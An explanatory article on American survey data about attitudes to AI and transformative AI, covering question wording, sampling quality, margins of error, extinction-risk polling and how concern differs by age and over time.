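# Public attitudes to transformative AI by age, education and expertise, and how to explain it to different audiences

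## What do surveys about AI measure?

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are people's feelings, judgments and expectations about computer systems that do work people used to do, such as writing text, making images and taking decisions. Polling organisations measure these attitudes with surveys, and several in the United States now repeat the same questions every year. In the best recent surveys, more Americans are negative than positive about AI. Researchers also study how attitudes differ by age and education, and between the public and the people who build AI. Other research looks at whether explanations or warnings change people's minds.

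Much of the difficulty comes from the word "AI", which people, and most polls, use for both chatbots that draft emails and *transformative AI*. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Someone can welcome chatbots and dread transformative AI, or find chatbots irritating and still expect great things of their successors.

### Attitudes, emotions and risk perceptions

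An attitude is an overall judgment for or against something. When the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans in October 2026 whether AI is good or bad for society, 57% said bad and 42% said good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

Some survey questions measure emotion, or what people feel when AI comes up. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll, asked people "How excited are you about AI" and, in a separate question of the same form, how concerned they were. It found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Because these figures add up to 115%, at least 15% must be both.

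A risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a danger is, with the feelings attached to that judgment. Ipsos found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. "High risk" combines likelihood and severity, but people can rate a danger high on one and low on the other. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about each separately for fifteen global dangers, in a survey for a report published in 2019. Respondents rated weapons of mass destruction the most severe danger, but less likely to do harm than most of the others (*Appendix C*). Harmful consequences of AI came joint last on likelihood and second to last on severity, but the survey took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

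A person's answers to these three kinds of question may not agree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

The best-known American question on the subject mostly measures emotion. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked national samples six times since 2021 how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". People can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. This is the *concern question*. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% both equally. The answers have moved sharply only once, when the more-concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew's 2021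 wording was slightly different ("artificial intelligence computer programs"), but the present wording was already in use in December 2022, so a change of wording cannot explain the jump.

### What people have in mind

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Images and videos were named by 7%, and generative AI or large language models (the systems underneath chatbots) by 6%. In the full list of answers, less than half a percent named AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own (Pew Research Center, 2026).

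Suppose a respondent thinks of ChatGPT and tells Pew that AI makes them more concerned than excited. The worry may be about wrong answers, pupils who no longer write their own essays, or what happens to personal data. None of this reveals what the same person would think of AI that did most paid work, because the person has not been considering it. The concern question adds to the problem, since the phrase "in daily life" points respondents towards the AI they already meet. The 8% who think of robots are not clearly a better guide. A film villain is a poor stand-in for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. (A first association is only that, of course. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may have thought hard about its successors too.)

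Zhang and Dafoe found some direct evidence that people judge AI differently from more powerful forms of it. They asked the same respondents whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines better than a typical human at almost every economically relevant task. Support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. The correlation between the two answers was 0.61, where 1 would mean that one answer predicts the other perfectly, so a person's view of AI was only a fair guide to their view of high-level machine intelligence. College graduates were more supportive of AI than the least educated respondents were, but this difference disappeared for high-level machine intelligence.

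The name a survey uses for the technology seems to matter less than which technology it describes. In a survey experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to questions about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and agreement that the technology needs careful management was about the same in all three groups. But a question that names a familiar product may well get a more favorable answer. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 41% called "programs like ChatGPT" good for America and 40% called them bad. It is hard to judge how much the name contributed to that even split, because "good" had led by 20 points on the same question five months earlier.

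### Who answers

For a *probability sample*, the pollster chooses people at random, so the results apply to a whole population with a known margin of error. Pew Research Center mails letters to a random selection of households from a Postal Service list that covers 90% to 98% of the population, according to its *Methodology* (2026). In each household, it selects the adult with the next birthday. Nobody can volunteer for the panel, and those who accept the invitation take surveys from time to time.

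Most people Pew tries to recruit decline or drop out at some stage. For the June 2026 survey, 12% had responded to the first recruitment survey, 74% of those invited then agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the active members in the sample completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew then weights the answers by age, education, party, 2024 vote and a dozen or so other traits, so that groups underrepresented in the sample count for more. This works if people who didn't take part would have answered like similar people who did. Pollsters can check voting surveys against an official count, but no such count exists for concern about AI.

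An *opt-in panel* is a pool of survey takers who signed themselves up, usually for small rewards. It is cheaper, but it attracts people who click through surveys just for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put questions with known answers to an opt-in sample of 11,114 people. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Mercer's team had made up. Overall, 18% failed at least one of four such questions. The share was especially high among those who gave their age as 18 to 29, which was probably false in many cases. College graduates and people with a high school education or less also failed more often than people in between. Bad data concentrated in these groups is especially harmful to comparisons of attitudes by age or education. Removing everyone who failed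 a question improved the results on most measures, but Mercer found no method that reliably caught the remaining bogus respondents.

Opt-in polls can produce large errors. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center (2024) repeated the question on its random panel, with the same wording and format, 3% agreed.

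Specialists disagree about when to trust opt-in polls. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a good shorthand for accuracy. Both work for a survey firm that runs both kinds of survey, so they have an interest in the answer as well as experience of the problem. The cumulative response rate of 3% gives their argument some support. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at Pew, partly agrees in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling. Kennedy says that some random-sample polls at recent elections were far off because of poor weighting, and that an opt-in poll can do about as well when the aim is a single figure for all adults, but thinks opt-in polls fail for young adults and rare opinions. That seems a reasonable rule for AI polls too, which means giving some trust to an opt-in figure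 for the whole country but very little to one for people under 30.

Readers cannot always tell which kind of sample a poll used. CBS News (2026) described the 2,064 adults in its May poll on AI as "a nationally representative sample" and gave a margin of error of 2.7 points. YouGov, which conducted the poll, builds its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* explains.

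### Five surveys, five wordings

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all using probability samples, to see how much the result depends on the question. The five are the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos surveys, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
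|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | Feelings about growing use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | none offered | 34% |
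| Ipsos for ABC News, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | none offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the ratio varies. Pew found nearly six concerned Americans for every excited one, while Ipsos found fewer than three who call AI bad for every two who call it good. A writer could therefore cite accurate figures to show either overwhelming hostility or a divided country.

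Much of the difference between the polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. When they do, between a third and a half of respondents choose it, and these respondents do not seem to come equally from both sides. Ipsos, which offered no middle answer, found a negative share 18 points higher than Gallup's and a positive share 33 points higher. This suggests that most people in Gallup's middle are mild supporters who say "good" when they have to choose, but the inference is rough because the questions also differ in other ways and were asked five months apart. It is still a reason not to read Pew's 9% as the share of Americans who see any good in AI.

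Respondents also answer differently when asked about AI's effect on society and its effect on themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally and 50% called it good for them. Pew found a similar gap in February: 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% a negative effect on themselves. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) describes a November 2025 Fox News poll in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% a good thing for society. Quinnipiac's 34% for "more good than harm" is also about day-to-day life but is well below Fox's 50%. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will do*, while Fox asked whether AI *is* good and polled voters rather than all adults. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap.

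Answers depend even more on the area of life in question. Quinnipiac's respondents split almost evenly on health care (45% more harm, 43% more good) but leaned heavily toward harm in education (64% to 27%). Across thirteen areas in Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, the positive share minus the negative share ranged from plus 41 points for medical research to minus 63 for personal privacy. Answers to a general question about "AI" reflect some average of these areas, and each respondent decides which ones to consider.

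The size of the recent change in attitudes depends on the question. Between 2025 and 2026, the share answering "more harm than good" rose from 31% to 39% in Gallup's surveys and from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's. The share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited hardly moved, from 50% to 52%. One possible reason is that someone who went from slightly more concerned than excited to alarmed would give Pew the same answer both times.

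Although answers change a lot with wording, people seem to hold fairly stable views of AI rather than making up an answer on the spot. The wording determines which part of those views a pollster records. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, close to the 0.66 for how often they used AI, a plain question about their own behaviour.

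### How large a gap has to be

Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for its June survey. If Pew repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 would come within 1.8 points of the figure for all adults. The margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not errors from question wording or from any difference between the 3% who took part and everyone else.

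The margin grows as the group gets smaller, in proportion to the square root of the sample size. A quarter of the respondents means twice the margin. For a subgroup of 500 people within Pew's 3,488, the margin is therefore about

$$1.8 \times \sqrt{3488/500} \approx 4.8 \text{ points.}$$

This calculation assumes that the subgroup has the same *design effect* as the whole sample, which is the factor by which weighting and the sampling plan increase the variance of the results. This assumption is usually accurate enough. For the survey's 1,513 Republicans, the same formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, and Pew Research Center publishes 2.8.

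Suppose that 54% of 500 younger adults and 50% of 500 older adults are more concerned than excited about AI. Each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points. Both could be off, so the margin for the gap between them is larger, at 4.8 times the square root of two, or about 6.8 points. Younger adults could be ahead by nearly 11 points or behind by nearly 3, so the survey would give very little support to a headline about anxious youth.

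By comparison, the same survey found a real difference between parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. These groups are larger, with margins of error of 2.6 and 2.8 points. The seven-point gap is well above the combined margin of about 3.8 points.

Age groups are often much smaller than 500. Annenberg had 213 respondents aged 18 to 29, and its weighting reduces precision more than Pew's does (Annenberg's design effect is 1.67). A figure near 50% for these young adults therefore has a margin of error of almost 9 points, and the margin for a difference between them and older adults is larger.

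## How seriously does the public take transformative AI?

Most Americans expect AI to become far more capable than it is today. Most also think it could threaten human survival and want companies to slow down. But very few count AI among the country's most important issues, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their worry.

### What people expect, and when

Few polls distinguish transformative AI from everyday AI. One exception is a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is based on the survey, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of system. *Expert-level AI* would match skilled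 human experts across a wide range of tasks, for instance by running a scientific research project from start to finish without human guidance. *Superhuman AI* would far exceed the best humans at virtually every mental task and could design even better AI. Either would probably be transformative if widely used.

About half of respondents (49%) expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Only 15% thought something would prevent expert-level AI altogether, and 23% thought so for superhuman AI. People aged 55 and over were more likely than younger adults to think expert-level AI would arrive (79% against 72%), as were college-educated people compared with everyone else (80% against 72%).

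In giving these dates, respondents may have been repeating what they had just read, because the description of superhuman AI said that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. When YouGov asked Americans about present systems in a poll for *The Economist* in late May and early June 2026, 43% said that AI thinks and reasons worse than humans, 21% about the same and 17% better. If both results are roughly right, a good part of the public expects AI to improve greatly in a short time.

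### Could AI end humanity?

*Existential risk from AI* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser). It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern.

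"Could potentially" is a low bar, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. Other pollsters set the bar higher. *Politico* asked over 2,000 adults in September how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026; Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). YouGov showed respondents a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. The Ipsos figure for a high risk of extinction also meets this higher bar.

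| Answer | Poll, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | *Politico*, September | 63% |
| High risk of human extinction | Ipsos, October | 33% |
| AI likely to make humanity extinct | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
| Everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence | YouGov, May–June | 22% |
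| "Almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity | *Politico*, September | 17% |

Most Americans think AI could end humanity, and about a quarter think it probably will. Half of YouGov's respondents rejected the statement about superintelligence, more than twice as many as accepted it.

The polls differ in date as well as wording. Landymore reports that the *Politico* poll came just after a researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive had called on AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Such news may have raised the September figures, but it cannot explain most of the drop in figures down the table, because Ipsos asked its question in October and still found only 33%.

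Concern has grown over the longer run. Monmouth University found in February 2023 that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in a 2015 survey. The wording is close enough to Quinnipiac's to suggest a real increase, but not close enough to show how large it is. Since 2023, concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

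The 73% who fear for human survival probably include many who mainly fear what other people will do with AI, such as engineer a virus, rather than AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

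### Slower, or not at all?

Polls get much more consistent answers about the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. YouGov's figure for "too quickly" was 65%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a September poll of a probability sample of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. The share was lower in 2023, when Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% called AI development too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine.

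Age makes a less consistent difference. In a May 2025 Harris poll for Axios, 91% of Baby Boomers wanted companies to take AI slowly, compared with 63% of Millennials and 74% of Generation Z, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). But *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes under-30s as more concerned than people 60 and over.

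People's answers about what to do about the pace of AI depend heavily on the options they are given. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose one of four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. The Future of Life Institute reports 64% support for an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

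The 64% figure is so high partly because respondents could support several policies at once. In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have backed both. The two positions are compatible, since a country could pause first and proceed slowly afterwards. But many of the 64% might well choose slower development if they could pick only one. Quinnipiac's 30% is therefore a better estimate of the share of people whose first choice is a halt.

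Support for a permanent ban is similar, at least for the most powerful systems. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that humans can control it and make it safe. For expert-level AI, 17% said "never". The institute released these results alongside a public statement it had organised, which called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. That condition is close to the position of the 34% and stricter than what the remaining third or so want.

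Larger majorities appear when pollsters set safety against speed:

- The Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found 77% for getting AI right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, and 23% for speed even at the price of mistakes.
- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.
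- Gallup found 80% for keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows, and 9% for developing AI as quickly as possible.
- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% the reverse, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) notes.

The Harris question in particular makes caution easy to choose, because few people favour mistakes. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, a January 2024 survey, gave respondents an argument for each side: faster development would bring better lives and richer economies, while slower development would reduce safety risks. More respondents still preferred slowing down, but by 47% to 24%, with 29% taking neither side. Some of the gap between 47% and 80% may reflect the passage of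 time, but its size suggests that wording accounts for a good deal of it.

The AP-NORC poll also asked about priorities for government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Respondents evidently distinguished among the priorities, but they did not have to give up anything for human control, and few people would call it unimportant.

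### Why some people reject the warning

In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new opt-in sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed, and had them explain their answers in their own words. Its researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and could put a comment under more than one theme.

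The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems matter more. Many people objected to ranking AI alongside nuclear war or pandemics, and many brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat *yet*. Fewer argued that humans would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%) or thought it incapable of such harm (5%). Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction, which may surprise people who avoid talking about extinction because they fear that reaction.

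The 23.4% is a share of the people who disagreed, which is about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample. More people than that probably doubt that AI could cause extinction, since some will have given a different reason or agreed with the statement anyway. In another Rethink Priorities survey, respondents estimated the probability of extinction from AI. 13% said there was no chance, around 30% gave a figure between 0% and 4%, and the median answer was 15%.

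Younger people who disagreed were more likely to say that other problems matter more (43% of those below the median age of 30, against 28% of the rest). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming in a larger study. They also warn that people may not know why they hold a view, and may give a reason only because they are asked for one. The comments date from 2023, and people who wrote "not yet" then may answer differently now.

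### A settled view or a cheap answer?

The 73% may reflect a public that has thought about transformative AI and concluded that it is dangerous. Or most people may rarely think about it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer when a pollster brings up human survival.

The best evidence for the second reading is how low AI ranks among public issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but just 6% put AI among their top two issues. A full 25% did the first and not the second. That leaves about 2% of voters who both expect extinction and treat AI as a leading issue, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expect it. Those 2% are also only about a third of the voters who rank AI highly, so most people who care a lot about AI as an issue seem to have something else in mind, such as jobs. (With shares this small, rounding could change these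 fractions a good deal.)

Extinction does not seem to come up much without prompting either. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, far more people named chatbots than robots or science fiction, though that question was not about worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, named job losses, including Theusch's own, as the main concern. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

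The Bryson Gillette survey also suggests that people's answers are shallow. It asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said extinction was, 65% concentration of power, and 61% the transformation of human society and values. People who had thought about extinction would probably rate it further above a change in values. Respondents who did best on a test of what AI can already do rated it 13 points higher, at 79% to 66%. Among those who did worst, 48% called extinction a good reason and 50% called changed values one, which looks more like a general feeling about AI than a judgment of each risk. However, the figures combine "very good" and "somewhat good" reasons, so they may hide differences in how strongly people rated each risk.

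Other evidence suggests that people don't just agree with whatever they hear. YouGov showed respondents five statements about AI, and majorities agreed with four. For example, 65% agreed with Google's chief executive that AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot yet imagine, but only 22% agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone. Across different polls, fewer people also accept each stronger claim, and a majority still chose "too fast" when Pew let people say that they were not sure. In the *Politico* poll, only 26% thought that AI leaders' talk of extinction was a marketing stunt.

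The 19-point rise in concern among liberals is harder to interpret, because concern did not rise among conservatives. Careless answers would not produce that difference, so the change is real. But both groups have seen the same advances in AI, which suggests that some people are taking their view of the danger from their political side. If so, they hold that view sincerely but have not thought it through.

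People can also believe a risk is real and still give it low priority. Those who disagreed with the extinction statement most often said that other things mattered more, and many who agreed with it may feel the same way. The evidence fits a sincere worry that most people have not thought through and do not act on. It supports the claim that most Americans see a danger and want more caution, but not that they are demanding action on extinction in particular.

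Such a worry could quickly become politically important. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares it to opinion on abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls showed beforehand that the change would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain argues that AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. A hint of this appears in the same poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

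## How do feelings about AI differ by age?

Young Americans used to worry about AI much less than older Americans did, but most of that difference had gone by 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it went from 61% to 59%, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 4. On some other questions, young adults are now the most negative age group.

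### The concern question since 2021

| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. After that, concern among under-30s dipped slightly and then rose 16 points in two years, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points between 2023 and 2026. The national figure stayed between 50% and 52% largely because these changes offset each other.

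A difference between two groups of 500 people has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The rise among under-30s since 2023 is well above that. The remaining 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is below it, so the survey doesn't show which group is more concerned.

Gallup found the same shift among young adults using a different question and sample. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so young adults went from 10 points below the overall figure to 8 points above it.

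The evidence for a fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 is weaker. The share who were more excited than concerned barely changed (7% in 2023, 8% in 2026), so nearly all of the shift was to the middle answer. But Gallup reports that negative views increased in all age groups. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this fall until another survey finds a similar one.

### Who is most negative depends on the question

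*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports answers by age to Pew's February question about AI's effect over the next 20 years. The table shows some of these results alongside two from June.

| Share in 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (June) | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| Expect a negative effect on society (February) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
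| Not sure about the effect on society (February) | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| Expect a negative effect on themselves (February) | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Not sure about the effect on themselves (February) | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Expect fewer jobs in the next 20 years (June) | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |
| Ever use chatbots (February) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily (February) | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |

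The oldest group has the highest figure in the first row and the lowest in the second. One likely reason is that the February question let people say they were not sure, and a fifth of those aged 65 and over did. The concern question has no such option, so an older person with no firm view of AI may choose "more concerned" instead.

If we exclude people who were unsure, 52% of under-30s and 44% of people 65 and over expected AI to have a negative effect on society. This reduces the gap between them from 13 points to 8. On AI's effect on themselves, the gap nearly disappears, with 42% of under-30s and 39% of people 65 and over expecting it to be negative. Older people seem less negative than the young on these questions partly because fewer of them have an opinion.

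The time frame may matter too. The concern question is about daily life, which is as relevant to a 75-year-old as to anyone else. But many people of that age don't expect to live to the end of the period a 20-year forecast covers, so they may have less reason to think about it.

Other questions show little difference by age. In Pew's February survey, 61% to 65% of each age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University found that 78% of Generation Z adults (born 1997 to 2008) and 82% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) were very or somewhat concerned about AI. It found a much larger difference when it asked about a specific use, letting the military use AI to select targets. Generation Z opposed this by 69% to 24%, while the oldest respondents (born 1928 to 1945) supported it by 47% to 32%.

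### What young adults have become more worried about

Worry that AI will reduce jobs has grown in every age group, most of all among adults under 30. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of under-30s who said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. It rose from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. Under-30s were less pessimistic than people aged 30 to 64 in 2024, but by 2026 the two groups were about equally pessimistic.

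Gallup asked about the next ten years and found an even faster change. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Generation Z was the most pessimistic group in Quinnipiac's poll, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the oldest generation.

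Young adults also worry about AI's effects outside employment. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports that, in a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, the shares of people who expect AI to have a negative effect on the environment and on school education over the next 20 years rose sharply. Young adults drove both increases. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) finds that the public is split on whether AI will make patients' health better or worse, but young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022.

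Young adults are also losing trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup they had at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

### Age, generation or events?

A 25-year-old in 2026 is young, was born around 2001, and has just lived through several years of rapid progress in AI. Any of these could affect how that person feels about AI. Researchers distinguish between *age effects*, which come from a person's stage of life, *cohort effects*, which are the lasting effects of when they were born, and *period effects*, which come from events that influence everyone alive at the time.

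Surveys like Pew's cannot fully separate the three, because a person's age is always the year minus their birth year. Suppose that concern rises or falls steadily with each of them:

$$\text{concern} = a \times \text{age} + p \times \text{year} + c \times \text{birth year}$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $c$ are the sizes of the three effects. Since age − year + birth year is always zero, adding any number to $a$ and $c$ and subtracting it from $p$ leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, suppose events raise everybody's concern by one point a year. The data would look the same if events had no effect, but people became one point more concerned with each year of age, and people born a year later were one point more concerned at the same age. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same answers.

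Generation Z adults and adults under 30 were practically the same people in 2026, so a single poll from that year can't show whether they feel as they do about AI because they are young or because they belong to Generation Z.

Sudden changes in attitudes are easier to interpret than steady trends. Concern about AI jumped in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those few months people barely aged and almost nobody moved into the next age group, so events are the only plausible explanation. The jump came in the months after ChatGPT's release.

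The later rise among under-30s was slower, but still too fast to come mainly from new people entering the group, so many people must have changed their minds. Between 2023 and 2026, about three of the group's twelve birth years turned 30 and left, and three new ones came in. If 42% of people in the other nine had still been more concerned than excited, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be for the group's total to reach 55%. This assumes that birth years are of equal size and that those who stayed were typical of the group in 2023.

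Growing three years older probably didn't change them much either. In 2023, people aged 30 to 49 were 6 points more concerned than under-30s and on average about 16 years older. At that rate, three years would add only about one point. The two groups also belong to different generations, so the comparison is imperfect, but ageing would need to have many times that effect to explain a 13-point rise.

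That leaves events between 2023 and 2026 as the most likely explanation, and these evidently affected young people more than older people. It is unclear why. If the reason is their stage of life, today's 25-year-olds should worry less as they settle into careers, and the next group of young adults will worry instead. If the reason is something lasting about their generation, they will still be worried in their forties. Pew could start to distinguish between these explanations by asking the same question in the mid-2030s.

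### Possible causes

People in their thirties and forties use chatbots about as much as under-30s do and are just as likely to expect job losses, yet their concern rose by only 3 points from 2023 to 2026. A good explanation of the change among young adults has to account for the difference between the two groups.

The most common explanation is that AI threatens entry-level jobs. 赵 (2026) makes this argument in *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* ("Young Americans' attitudes to AI take a sharp turn"), a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, and adds that people with established careers are less negative. This would explain the difference between the two age groups well. A 40-year-old and a 22-year-old may both expect AI to destroy jobs, but the 40-year-old can more easily imagine keeping their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, far more people expected fewer job opportunities in general than worried about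 their own job.

It is less certain whether AI has made it harder to find a first job. The Cailian report describes the effect on American hiring as hard to quantify, with some signs that junior hiring has slowed. Still, attitudes depend on what people believe, and alarming news has been easy to find. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April, both citing investment in AI as the reason.

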